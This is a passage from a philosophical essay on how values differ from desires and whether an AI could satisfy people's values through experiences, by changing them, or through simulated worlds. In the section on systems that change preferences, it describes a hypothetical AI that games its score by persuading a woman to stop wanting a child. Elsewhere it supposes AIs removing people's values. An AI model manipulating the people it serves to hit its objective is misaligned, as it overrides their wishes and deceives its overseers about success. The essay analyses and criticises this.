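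The mother in Watson's example, who has an urge to drown her child but sees nothing good in it, is harder for this view to explain. Oddie could say that drowning the child briefly appears good to her despite what she believes, or that her urge, like the radio man's, isn't a desire. The first answer is hard to believe of most parents who have had such thoughts. The second is more plausible, but it makes the view partly a proposal about how to use the word "desire", because she has an urge that she doesn't value whether or not we call it a desire.

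### Looking for the mark of a value

If values are a subset of our desires in the broad sense, we should be able to say which ones they are. How long a desire lasts doesn't seem to distinguish them, though people often suggest that values last longer than mere wants. A man who has smoked for forty years has wanted cigarettes for longer than he has wanted most things, yet he may never have valued them, and a woman can value her daughter within a minute of the birth.

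Goldman's idea that values are *central* improves on this, because a desire can be central to someone's life without being old. But addictions can be central too. A heavy user may choose her friends, job and flat according to how easily she can get the drug. Goldman also requires central desires to be rational, so he can exclude her craving as irrational, but centrality alone doesn't exclude it.

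Endorsement on reflection is a more promising way to distinguish values from desires, and several of the accounts of valuing rely on it. The standard counterexample is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who has grown up believing that slaves are property. He befriends Jim, a runaway slave, and can't turn him in, although he believes he ought to and reproaches himself for failing. Following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Kauppinen argues in *Lovers of the Good* (2006) that Huck values Jim as a person. His wish to help is closely connected to how he sees Jim and what he feels about him, and he even apologises to him. His belief that he should turn Jim in is abstract and has little connection with the rest of his outlook.

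One could reply that Huck *would* endorse his loyalty to Jim if he reflected better. That seems likely, but the test then depends on an imaginary Huck with better information or judgement, and we have to decide how to improve him. If we choose the improvements because they lead him to side with Jim, we learn nothing new from the test. Goldman leaves endorsement out of his account for the related reason that a person may not recognise some of the values her behaviour reveals.

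People also endorse some desires without valuing them in any serious sense. A girl may like to arrange her pillows a particular way before she goes to sleep. If asked, she would say she is happy to like them that way, but it would be odd to list this among her values.

Judging something worthwhile doesn't guarantee valuing it either, as shown by the woman who thinks Latin is worth learning but doesn't care about it. Watson later acknowledged that his early account had conflated valuing with judging good. A football supporter may value something without judging it worthwhile. He says that football is a silly game and that it makes no difference to the world who wins, but he plans his year around his team's matches and is miserable for days when they lose. A defender of judgement might say that deep down he thinks it matters. But if the only evidence for this hidden judgement is how much he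 cares, it can't serve as an independent test of what he values.

The visit to the depressed friend suggests another way to tell values from desires, which is that values move us even when nothing about the action appeals. This fits many people's experience of noticing their values most when they would rather be doing something else. But the radio man also acts without being attracted to what he is doing, and he doesn't value having radios on. Heathwood describes a being that plays chess to win but would not mind losing, much like the computer Deep Blue. It has a goal, but it seems wrong to say that it values victory. The thought of her son's safety delights the sailor's mother, and she would not value his safety any less because of that.

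Each of these marks is either missing from some values or present in some other desires, and most have both problems. There may still be a difference between values and other desires. Kauppinen reports that Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder began from the hypothesis that valuing is a *cluster concept*. Believing that something is good, being motivated to promote it, feeling guilty about failing to promote it and wanting to desire it all count towards valuing it, but none of them is necessary or sufficient. On this view, the nurse clearly values sobriety, the girl's pillows clearly aren't a value, and Huck's loyalty is disputed because he has some of the features and lacks others. The distinction would then be a matter of degree.

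### Wentworth: what feels "yummy" to imagine

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, takes nearly the opposite approach in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (LessWrong, November 2025), using appeal to identify what people value. He suggests finding out what you value by imagining various things and noticing which ones feel "yummy", meaning that they fill you with yearning and seem as if they would make you more complete. His own list includes a mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds, a great night of dancing, some dishes at particular restaurants, and sitting alone on his balcony looking at the city.

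Wentworth contrasts values with what he calls Goodness, the messages people spread about what others should value. Children learn from parents, teachers and films that it is good to share and not to steal. Wentworth thinks many of these messages are useful and warns readers not to discard them carelessly, partly because people who break the rules lose others' trust. But he doesn't think the messages describe what people actually value. He gives the example of a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. The condemnation usually doesn't change whom the man is attracted to, and only adds shame or loneliness.

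This example seriously challenges accounts based on reflection. When calm, the man may sincerely judge that his attraction is bad and wish he didn't have it. He resembles the nurse in both respects, yet many of us would not want to say that his real values are the ones he learned from the people who condemn him. Wentworth can explain this, because the man feels no yearning for the life they recommend.

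The first commenter, whom Wentworth calls Steve, objected that what Wentworth describes is closer to what people ordinarily call "desires" than to "values". He also thought Wentworth had overlooked norms that people absorb so thoroughly they feel like their own, as when a twelve-year-old girl is wildly enthusiastic about a style of clothes because older teenagers and celebrities wear it. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if the thought of it excites her in its own right, wherever the enthusiasm originally came from. If she is mostly anxious or yearning to be liked, then she values being liked, not the style.

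Another commenter agreed with Steve and gave a counterexample. Helping sick friends is one of this commenter's considered values, but the thought of buying groceries for a sick friend and leaving them on the doorstep is merely annoying. A footnote of Wentworth's suggests an answer. When he first imagines his theory of minds, he feels a mild "ugh", because he has tried to develop one and failed. The yearning comes when he sets that aside and imagines the finished theory. Similarly, the commenter may find the shopping tedious but the thought of the friend eating properly and getting well appealing.

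This answer works for many chores but not all. Suppose a man promised an unpleasant uncle, now dead, that he would keep the uncle's grave tidy. He doesn't enjoy the gardening and feels nothing at the thought of a tidy grave, but he drives there every month because he thinks promises matter. On Wentworth's proposal, he doesn't value keeping this promise, but most people would probably say he does.

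The second commenter also pointed out that the question "What do you value?" is mainly about what someone finds desirable, while "What are your values?" is mainly about ethical principles. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches*, a philosophical paper on authenticity, describes three senses of "valuing" and argues that only one, "thick" valuing, expresses a person's practical identity. So some of the dispute about Wentworth's proposal is about words. He uses "values" to mean roughly desires in the narrow sense, while his critics use it for something closer to what Watson meant.

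A commenter also asked whether our values are the feelings themselves or the things in the world that trigger them. If they are the feelings, the commenter wrote, we will one day be able to produce them artificially at almost no cost. That would make the experience premise true. Wentworth answered that neither description is exactly right, but that, loosely speaking, our values are the real-world things and "definitely not the feelings themselves".

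As another comment suggests, "trigger" is not quite the right word, because what triggers a feeling can differ from what the feeling is about. Pavlov's dog probably feels pleasure when it hears the bell that announces its food, but it presumably wants the food. Similarly, a forged letter would trigger joy in the sailor's mother, but the joy would be about her son.

Wentworth's test can give the right result here if the mother imagines the whole situation. She feels the yearning when she imagines her son walking ashore, but presumably feels horror when she imagines him drowned and herself smiling over a forged letter, even though she knows the woman in that scene is happy. She is responding to the state of affairs she imagines, not to the pleasant feeling it contains. So a person can accept the account of values closest to ordinary desire and still reject the experience premise.

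### When people say that someone "values" a thing

One reader asked Wentworth about a sadist who loves torturing animals and has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. Wentworth accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. He added that a lone sadist in our world would have practical reasons to refrain, such as wanting to keep his friends. Many people are reluctant to call torture one of a person's values, even if he yearns for it, and experiments have studied this reluctance.

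Knobe and Roedder asked people about George, a man whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version, he believes that he should favour people of his own race, but he sometimes feels drawn to treat everyone equally. He feels guilty about his racist actions and wishes he could get rid of this desire for equality. In the other version, the two sides are reversed, so he believes in equality but feels drawn towards discrimination. People tended to say that the first George valued racial equality but that the second did not value racial discrimination. Yet the two Georges have the same psychological structure and differ only in the moral quality of what they are drawn to.

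Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, repeated a version of this study with 54 undergraduates. Each student read about a man called Jim, who felt drawn towards either racial equality or racial discrimination but rejected that pull on reflection. The students then rated their agreement that, despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually valued what he was drawn to. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), the average was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination. The difference is clear, but 4.41 is close to the midpoint of 5, so on average the students agreed only weakly that Jim valued equality.

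Newman and colleagues think people's beliefs about a person's *true self*, who he really is deep down, explain this. People tend to assume that everyone's true self is good. The students agreed more that Jim's true self drew him towards equality (4.07) than towards discrimination (5.63), and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in what they said he valued. Their ratings of his feelings and of his beliefs hardly differed between the two stories. Ratings taken at the same time can't show which causes which, since a student might first decide what Jim values and then infer his true self from it, so Newman and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed people's beliefs about the true self directly.

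In an earlier study they describe, the answers depended on the respondents' own moral views. When a man's considered belief was that homosexuality was acceptable, liberals tended to count this belief as part of his true self and conservatives did not. When he believed it was wrong, the pattern reversed.

People seem to use the word "values" in the same way outside experiments. Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, searched the web for passages containing phrases such as "she values *x*" or "he thinks *x* is good". Two raters judged that the writer also regarded *x* as good in 93 per cent of the "values" passages, but in only 40 per cent of the "thinks *x* is good" passages. Writers may just choose "values" more often when they are praising someone, so this doesn't prove that approval is part of the word's meaning.

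Knobe and Roedder concluded that people look for moral goodness, among other features, when they apply the concept of valuing. Kauppinen accepts that our own values influence what we say other people value, but he thinks the concept itself is purely psychological. He argues that when we interpret someone, we generally try to make sense of her as a consistent person who cares about good things. George's attitudes conflict, so we fill in the rest of his psychology in the way that makes him most reasonable, and we imagine the first George as another Huck Finn. Kauppinen adds that we readily attribute terrible values to Hitler because nothing suggests that he was divided.

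The students' ratings of Jim's beliefs count slightly against Kauppinen's explanation. Charity might have led them to doubt that Jim really believed in discrimination, but they showed no sign of this. With so few participants, though, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Kauppinen could also say that charity affects which of Jim's attitudes seem truly his own, which would bring his explanation close to that of Newman and colleagues.

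Either explanation casts some doubt on our verdict that the nurse values sobriety and not morphine. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) suspects that such verdicts depend on our thinking that the drug is bad. He imagines the reverse case, in which a woman is strongly averse to heroin but wishes she could lose her aversion and fit in with her friends. People tend to count the aversion as part of her true self even though she rejects it.

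Knobe then gives a case with no moral element. A student has to choose between two subjects, A and B. She stays up at night reading about A, but whenever she reflects on the choice, she concludes that she should study B. He reports that in cases like this, most people think her attraction to A comes from her true self. His evidence is about the true self, so it applies to valuing only if the two are as closely connected as Newman and colleagues believe. If they are, reflective judgement matters less to our ordinary idea of valuing than the nurse's case suggests.

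These experiments concern how people use a word, so they can't show that the nurse's craving and her regard for sobriety are the same kind of state. But they are a reason to be careful about calling one of them her value. Someone who says an AI should serve people's values and not their desires may partly mean that it should serve the desires he approves of.

### Wanting and liking

Wentworth's word "yummy" suggests both a pull towards something and pleasure in having it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and other researchers have found that these depend on partly separate brain processes, which they call "wanting" and "liking". *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), a LessWrong post by lukeprog, summarises the research and uses it to argue that people want more than pleasure.

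Researchers measure liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and do it more when they are hungry. They gape at very concentrated salt, but lick their lips at it when their bodies are short of salt. People in the same condition report that it tastes pleasant. Researchers can measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward.

Dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, affects wanting much more than liking. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food and are less easily distracted, but they don't show more signs of enjoying it. In people, drugs that increase dopamine raise ratings of wanting more of the drug, but not of liking it. Blocking dopamine makes people want cocaine and amphetamine less but doesn't reduce the pleasure of taking them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine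 neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as people without the disease.

Perhaps the most striking experiment used rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives. They had never found concentrated salt pleasant, so they could not have learned to want it from past pleasure. But researchers recorded the brain activity associated with wanting as soon as the rats encountered it while short of salt.

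This is good evidence that not every desire is a desire for pleasure. It helps fill the gap that Sober found in Butler's argument, since it suggests that at least some wants don't arise from an expectation of pleasure based on past experience. It is weaker evidence against the experience premise, because a rat that wants salt may simply want the taste, which is an experience even if the rat doesn't want it for the sake of pleasure.

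A commenter on the post suggested that an experience machine could stimulate the brain's wanting system as well as its liking system. It could, but this would make its user want more things, or want them more strongly, without helping her get them. For example, it could make her crave a walk in the mountains without taking her there.

The research separates desire from pleasure but doesn't address valuing, so it doesn't show that values differ from desires. The nurse might crave morphine more and more while enjoying it less, and neither change would affect her judgement that sobriety is better. The research does complicate the narrow sense of "desire". Heathwood says that if you are genuinely attracted to something and believe you have it, you take pleasure in it. By that standard, if fulfilling a craving brings no pleasure, either the craving was not genuine attraction or the attraction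 ended when the drug arrived. But the craving also differs from the radio man's condition, because the person feels strongly drawn to the drug. Heathwood's two senses may leave out this feeling of being drawn to something, which can exist without much enjoyment.

### Ordinary desires are about the world too

Suppose all these difficulties turned out to be fatal, and valuing something were just a way of desiring it. The experience premise would still be false. Lauria and Deonna describe a common view on which someone whose belief doesn't match the facts should change the belief, but someone whose desire doesn't match them should try to change the facts. This applies to the most ordinary wants, and the argument against the experience premise needs nothing more:

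1. A desire that something be so is fulfilled only if it is so.
2. Having the experience of its being so often doesn't make it so.
3. So there are many desires that the experience alone doesn't fulfil.

Values don't appear in this argument, and replacing "desire" with "value" throughout would make it neither stronger nor weaker.

It also works for desires in the narrow sense. Being attracted to something partly involves feeling, but what attracts us need not be a feeling. Heathwood's examples include getting a job offer, seing one's candidate win an election and making a free throw in basketball. A voter who is thrilled by the thought of her candidate winning does not get what she wants from a false report of victory. Heathwood thinks desire theories of welfare have the advantage of avoiding the experience machine objection, and his own version does not rely on a separate attitude of valuing.

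Whether an experience is enough depends on what a person's attitude is *about*. Whether the attitude is a value or a mere craving is a different question, and any combination is possible:

| | About her own experience | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| She craves it but doesn't value it | The calm that morphine brings | The ruin of a rival, which she is ashamed of wanting |
| She values it | Peace of mind, for its own sake | Her son's safety |

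An AI could supply everything in the left-hand column, including the peace of mind she values, by producing the right experience, but it couldn't supply anything in the right-hand column that way. A forged newspaper story about her rival's bankruptcy, for example, would please her while leaving the rival rich.

The distinction between values and desires also doesn't rule out an AI fulfilling a person's values by other means. If the woman's son is in danger at sea, an AI might guide a lifeboat to him. The rescue would be the same whether she valued his safety, craved it or both.

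Many ordinary desires, like many values, concern *how* something comes about, so this alone doesn't make values harder to fulfil. The chemist wants to make the discovery herself, but a small child who wants to tie her own shoes is also furious if her father does it for her, and she need not have any considered view about the worth of independence. Her father could still help by showing her how to make the loop and leaving the rest to her.

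## Could an AI satisfy a value by changing the person who holds it?

An AI that can't give a woman what she values could instead change her until she stops valuing it or starts to value something she already has. This is the last of the three arguments that an AI can satisfy any value.

John Wentworth, who suggested finding out what you value by noticing what feels "yummy", discussed a very small case of this with a commenter on another of his essays, *What Is the Alignment Problem*. His essay explained values by a model in which the brain treats its own reward signals as evidence about which things have value. The commenter objected that this picks out people's desires. When his nose itches he desires to scratch it, but he wouldn't say that he values scratching it. (The commenter is almost certainly Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, because he refers to a discussion in his own work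 that matches Byrnes's *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*.)

Wentworth answered that scratching the itch is a value, though a minor one, and that a powerful AI acting on our values should make sure the nose gets scratched, other things being equal. Byrnes replied that he would be equally happy if the AI prevented the itch. But if he really wanted children, he would not accept an AI that solved the problem by removing the wish.

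### The removal test

Byrnes's reply suggests a test. Suppose a person has an attitude towards some outcome, and an AI offers her two options while she still has it:

- **Fulfilment:** the outcome comes about.
- **Removal:** the AI painlessly takes away the attitude, and the outcome doesn't come about.

The *removal test* is whether a person would accept having a value removed instead of fulfilled. Both options have to be free, safe and available, because people will settle for a substitute when they can't have what they want. After six failed rounds of fertility treatment, a woman might be glad to stop wanting children, but she would still have preferred a baby.

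Harry Frankfurt (2005) had made a closely related claim in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, that a person who cares about something also wants to go on wanting it, "at least until the goal has been reached". If the desire starts to fade, she tries to revive it, and if she neglects it, she feels that she has lapsed. By contrast, someone who idly feels like flicking away a crumb may be quite willing to do it, but would not care if the inclination vanished.

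Frankfurt insisted that flicking the crumb is not just a very low priority, because the person has no interest in keeping the desire at all. He could therefore reject Wentworth's suggestion that scratching an itch is a value with a small weight. But an itch is unpleasant, unlike the wish to flick a crumb, and Wentworth could reply that we value comfort rather than scratching itself. On that description, an AI that stops the itch has fulfilled the value, and Wentworth and Byrnes agree about what the AI may do.

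Frankfurt also did not think that seeing something as good in itself is enough for caring about it. In his example, according to a review of his book *The Reasons of Love*, he might want an ice cream simply for the pleasure of eating it, without caring about eating it.

In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined the opposite case, in which someone adds a desire. In his example, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning after that, you will wake with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire will be neither pleasant nor painful unless it goes unfulfilled for an hour, when it will become very painful. He will always give you plenty of the drug, and the injections won't feel like anything. Parfit thought hardly anyone would welcome this offer.

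Parfit was criticizing the theory that we can measure how well a life goes by adding up its fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting the unfulfilled ones. If each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10, fulfilling it adds 10 × 365 = 3,650 units a year, so the theory implies that you should be eager to start taking it. Parfit thought a better version would count only a person's preferences about her whole life or large parts of it, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction.

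His example also applies to an AI that gives people values the world already satisfies. It could make everyone long for the sun to rise, and billions of desires would then be fulfilled every morning. But if creating a desire and fulfilling it needn't benefit anyone, the AI wouldn't have achieved much.

### Five attitudes

| Attitude | What would fulfil it | Would its holder accept removal instead? |
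|---|---|---|
| An itch | A scratch | Yes, since she mainly wants the discomfort to stop |
| A craving for cigarettes | A cigarette | Usually, and many smokers would prefer it to the cigarette |
| A wish for children | Having children | Usually not, unless she thinks the wish came only from pressure by her family |
| A concern for justice | Fairer laws and fairer treatment | No, since the injustice would continue and she would no longer oppose it |
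| Grief | Nothing available, if grief involves wanting the dead person back | Often not at first, though she may want the pain to ease |

Smokers would differ on whether they want their craving removed. A man who is trying to quit would gladly lose it, but a man who enjoys smoking and plans his evenings around it might refuse. His refusal would be some evidence that smoking matters to him in a way it doesn't to the man who wants to quit.

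Grief doesn't fit the test well because fulfilment isn't an option. On the day of her husband's funeral, a widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief. She may think that grieving is part of loving him and that feeling nothing would be a kind of desertion, even though she doesn't value being in pain. Two years later she might be relieved that the grief is fading, which wouldn't show that she never valued him. The test reveals more here about how she values her husband than about how she values her grief, because she would probably refuse on both occasions if the AI offered to remove her love for him along with the pain.

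In these examples, the removal test separates values from cravings, whether they are about the world or the person's own state of mind. A woman who is ashamed of wanting her rival's ruin would be happy to lose the wish, although it is about the world. If she values peace of mind for its own sake, she wouldn't agree to become agitated and stop caring about it, although it is her own mental state. The difference between values and desires didn't help to refute the experience premise, but it seems to matter when an AI offers to change people.

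### An appetite, a perfectionist and Huckleberry Finn

A hungry woman on her way to a good restaurant would be annoyed if an AI took away her appetite, even if it gave her all the nourishment she needed. She wants to go on wanting to eat, at least until dinner, so by Frankfurt's standard she seems to care about eating. Perhaps she does, if food is important in her life, or perhaps, like Frankfurt with his ice cream, she wants to stay hungry only because she will enjoy the meal more.

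One could revise the test so that the AI also replaces any enjoyment she would lose. If she only wanted a pleasant evening, she might then agree to lose her hunger and spend the evening at a concert. A woman who wants children would be less likely to accept an equally enjoyable life in which she didn't want them. This revision makes the test more accurate but harder to apply, since few people know how much they would enjoy a life they haven't led.

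A violinist who can't bear a single flaw in her recordings is a harder case. She is proud of the flawless ones, plans her months around practice, and thinks her standards are a reason to turn down concerts, so on most accounts of valuing she values flawless playing. But the perfectionism has made her miserable for years, and she would gladly lose it. She might prefer to lose only the misery and keep the standards, as many perfectionists no doubt would. But she may also believe that she can't have the standards without the misery, and choose to lose both. People can want to give up a value because it does them too much harm, and it would be odd to conclude that it was never a value.

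The test can also go wrong because people misjudge their own attitudes. Huckleberry Finn might have accepted out of guilt if an AI had offered to remove his sympathy for Jim, the runaway slave. The gay man in Wentworth's example might agree to lose his attraction to men for a similar reason. But we wouldn't want to conclude that Huck doesn't value Jim, or that the man's attraction is like an itch.

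These mistakes are to be expected, because the removal test relies on a person's attitude to her own attitude and so shares the weaknesses of Frankfurt's theory. People can also refuse for reasons unrelated to their values. A woman might refuse to let an AI remove a trivial preference because she doesn't want it to alter her mind at all. So refusal is good evidence that an attitude matters to someone, provided she has no general fear of tampering, but acceptance is weaker evidence that the attitude doesn't matter to her.

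Byrnes's own definition was slightly different, suggesting that people usually call something a value when both the thing itself and the thought of themselves doing it motivate them. A man who stays in bed after his alarm feels drawn to the pillow but not to the idea of himself lying there while he misses his train. Another commenter thought this was a conflict between two values, and remarked that if someone replaced the pillow with a wooden log, the man would be happy to picture himself getting the pillow back. The removal test helps a little here, because the man would probably be glad to lose his wish to stay in bed this morning but would not want to lose all interest in being comfortable.

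### Removing a value does not fulfil it

Removing a value does not satisfy it, even if the person accepts the removal. Suppose a woman wants to have children but has none, and an AI changes her until she has only values that the world already fulfils. She now has no unfulfilled values, but the AI has not satisfied her original value, because she still has no children. The argument was supposed to show that an AI can satisfy any value a person names, and she named this one before the AI changed her.

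The AI could reach the same result by making *V*₁ empty. If it put a woman in a permanent coma and she stopped valuing anything, she would have no unfulfilled values, but nobody would say that the AI had given her everything she cared about.

Values about what one is like are an exception. The nurse may value being free of her craving for morphine. An AI that removes the craving fulfils this value, because she values a change in herself. The same is true of a man who wants to become more patient, though he may want to do so by his own efforts.

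A defender might reply that the woman who no longer wants children has no reason to complain. She is content, she isn't deceived, and she would decline a child if someone offered her one. Philosophers have discussed this kind of reply for decades, because people often lose desires they have no hope of fulfilling.

### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes its belief about the grapes, but Elster was mostly interested in people whose wants shrink to fit what they can get, which he called *adaptive preference formation*. It happens without the person noticing and relieves the tension of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended. He thought the unnoticed process tends to make people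 belittle what they can't have, often more than they need to.

He was criticizing the idea that a society should aim to satisfy whatever wants its members have. The fox seems to lose nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they're sour, but he thinks so only because he couldn't have them. His indifference can therefore hardly justify keeping them from him. For the same reason, an AI that had removed a woman's wish for children could hardly defend itself by saying that she doesn't want any.

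Elster distinguished adaptation from manipulation, in which someone shapes another person's wants for their own purposes. An AI could use both. It might talk the woman out of her wish, or stop mentioning fertility treatment and let her get used to the idea of never having a child. Neither method would act directly on her brain, and she might describe the change as growing up.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes real people in much worse conditions. In a desert area near Mahbubnagar, in southern India, she met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it. They had known nothing else and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another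 woman, Jayamma, had carried bricks at a kiln for years, earning less than the men there, and accepted this as the way things were.

If we had asked the Mahbubnagar women beforehand which of their desires were unfulfilled, they might not have mentioned water. Nussbaum concluded that contentment is a poor guide to whether people have what they need, and proposed judging their situation by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health. Critics worry that such a list lets outsiders overrule the people concerned. She answered that governments should protect people's opportunities and let people decide whether to use them. In the case of the woman who wanted children, this principle would forbid an AI from taking away her opportunity to have them, but it wouldn't require her to have any.

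Nussbaum thought that adjusting our desires to reality is sometimes fine. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, get over it and are probably better off. She therefore thought that we can't identify the harmful cases from the psychology alone and also need a view about what is worth having. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to settle the matter without judging what is good for people. But without such a view, we would have to treat a woman who stops wanting enough food like a child who stops wanting wings.

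### The earlier self and the later self

Before the AI changed the woman, she would have called the change a disaster, but now she is glad of it.

Frankfurt's lectures contain a good case for the later self. Aristotle held that we are responsible for our characters because we help to cause them. Frankfurt disagreed and thought an attitude is a person's own if she identifies with it now, however she came by it. He even allowed that outside causes or blind chance might produce someone whose desires were in perfect harmony, and said this person would have as much freedom as we can conceive of. He also held that things are important to a person only because of what she actually cares about. If the woman has wholeheartedly stopped caring about having children, it seems she loses nothing important to her by not having any.

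Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, suggests that a desire may be truly part of someone because it fits with the other things she wants or matters to how she lives, even if she never freely adopted it. This view also supports the later self's claim that her new attitude is truly hers, but only after some time. On the day after the change, the woman still has a spare bedroom, savings for school fees and a husband who wants to be a father. Her indifference does not yet have the large role in her life that the old wish had. Ten years later, it may have.

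We also defer to later selves in ordinary life. A man who wanted to drive trains when he was six has not failed if he becomes a dentist and likes it. He probably got his early wish from a picture book, not by reasoning. The woman's wish for children also had causes, perhaps including her parents' hints and advertising.

But if the later self's approval is enough to justify a change, an AI can justify any change by producing the approval as part of it. It could turn a doctor into a contented gambler who sincerely says he has never been happier. Frankfurt's account of caring also gives the earlier self grounds to object. If caring includes a commitment to keep the desire alive, removing the desire overrides something that self was trying to do.

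Parfit gave an example in which the earlier self tries to protect itself. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Many people think she should refuse, even though he is her husband and is clear about what he now wants.

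Always deferring to the earlier self has bad results too. Before the programme in Mahbubnagar, the women might have said they were content, and they could not have predicted their later anger. This rule would treat that anger as an error introduced by the government. But always deferring to the later self would make the fox right about the grapes, so the order of the two selves can't settle the dispute between them.

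How the change happened seems to matter more. The women learned facts about health and gained options they hadn't had, while the fox lost interest because he had no options. It helps to ask whether the later self would still approve if she learned exactly how she had changed. A woman who discovers that an AI removed her wish for children because treatment was expensive may well be furious. She may also shrug, but that tells us little if the AI made her the sort of person who would. So it is best to ask her both before and after the change, and to worry if either answer is no.

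### Systems that change the preferences they serve

An AI can change what people want without drugs or surgery. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems already help form the preferences they are supposed to serve, while most alignment research treats those preferences as fixed. Their examples include recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, and people who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and AI romantic partners.

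One account divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. All of these change over time, and people form many of them while acting and choosing. For example, after choosing between two things, people often like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Even asking about a preference can alter it. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients would survive than when told how many would die, although the numbers were equivalent.

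Kanwal and Tran model a system's actions as affecting both the state of the world and the state of the person who evaluates it. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose an AI gets a score of 1 if a woman has no unfulfilled wish for a child at the end of the year, and 0 otherwise. Treatment has a 30 per cent chance of giving her a child, and persuasion has a 90 per cent chance of ending her wish:

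| | Expected score by her wishes at the end of the year | Expected score by her wishes at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Persuasion | 0.9 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the score in the first column will persuade her, even if its designers mean no harm. Scoring it by the wishes she had at the start prevents this, but would have left the women of Mahbubnagar without clean water, because they had no wish for it that the system could have found. This is a reason to agree with Kanwal and Tran that a fixed target isn't good enough.

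They propose that designers regulate how a system influences people over time. Changes in a person's preferences should be coherent and based on accurate beliefs, she should endorse them on reflection, and the system should support her agency and not manipulate her. They also point out that we already accept some deliberate shaping, such as moral education and anti-smoking campaigns, so a ban on all influence would be hard to defend. It would also be impossible to obey, because any system that people use regularly makes some choices easier than others.

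Their paper is a framework and doesn't measure how far AI systems change people's deepest values. Some of the research they cite suggests that such change has limits. Making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, and abstract values are relatively persistent. It may be much easier for an AI to change someone's taste in music than to end her wish for children. However, a system that talks to someone every day for ten years has far more opportunities to influence her than any experimenter has had, and many people are unsure whether they want children.

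The requirement that people endorse the changes on reflection brings back the dispute between earlier and later selves. If the system can influence the reflection, it can help produce the endorsement, which is presumably why Kanwal and Tran also require accurate beliefs and limits on manipulation. Designers could have someone other than the system ask people in advance which changes they would accept. The wording might still influence the answers, as it did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, but a woman who has not decided whether to have children could at least say whether she wants an AI to help her decide.

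## Can a simulated world or an artificial friend be the real thing?

The experience machine produces only what its user sees and feels. A defender of the AI argument who accepts that this isn't enough can ask the AI to build a world instead. It could make a virtual mountain with weather and loose rocks, and leave a climber to find her own way up, knowing she might fail. If she reached the top, she would have done more than have an experience, and perhaps this is what she wanted. The defender would no longer need the experience premise, because he would be claiming that the AI had supplied what she wanted and not just the experience of it.

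### Are virtual things real?

The best-known defence of this idea is *The Virtual and the Real*, in which the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual reality is a kind of genuine reality and that virtual objects are digital objects. On his view, when someone strokes a virtual cat and it purrs, the cat exists and the purring happens, both in a computer. Chalmers opposes *virtual fictionalism*, the view that the cat is fictional, like a dog in a novel. He also argues that perception in virtual reality needn't be an illusion, and that life in a virtual world can have roughly the same sort of value as life outside one.

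It is easiest to accept that choices and achievements in a simulated world are real. A climber there decides where to put each foot, unlike the user of Nozick's experience machine, who lives through experiences she picked in advance. If two friends play chess in a virtual café, the pieces are made of data, but the winner has really won. A mathematician who proves a theorem there has really proved it, because the theorem is also true outside the simulation.

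Champagne (2024), a critic of Chalmers, recounts how the actor Keanu Reeves told a teenager about a film whose hero defends reality against an all-encompassing simulation. The teenager replied, "Who cares if it's real?" Champagne thinks Chalmers would agree with the teenager. But the teenager, like Faggella, thinks it doesn't matter whether things are real, while Chalmers thinks virtual things are real. Someone who cares a great deal about reality can therefore accept Chalmers's view and still reject the experience premise.

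The main objection is that virtual things are only fictions. Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real calculator because it is organised in the same way as an ordinary one and does the same sums. Juul (2019) replies in *Virtual Reality* that virtual reality and games always copy only selected parts of their source material. The designer of even the most detailed virtual car might include the steering and the dents but leave out the rust.

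In *Virtual Realism*, Beisbart (2019) compares virtual environments with scientists' computer simulations. A simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, although something real is happening inside the computer. Beisbart objects that Chalmers doesn't properly specify what virtual objects are, so his realism ends up close to fictionalism. Chalmers replied to both critics in *The Virtual as the Digital*, where he says more about what digital objects and data structures are.

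The AI argument depends less on this dispute than one might expect. Realists and fictionalists can agree that a virtual cat has no lungs and that the data behind it exist. Whether or not we call the cat real, it may fully satisfy a man who wants something soft to stroke in the evenings, but it can't satisfy a vet who wants to relieve the suffering of cats unless it can suffer. An achievement can also be real when it involves something fictional, as when an actor learns the part of Hamlet.

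Juul's point about selective copying suggests it is more useful to ask whether the virtual version includes the part the person values. It easily can for chess, proofs and conversation, but a virtual dinner can't feed anyone, even if it tastes right.

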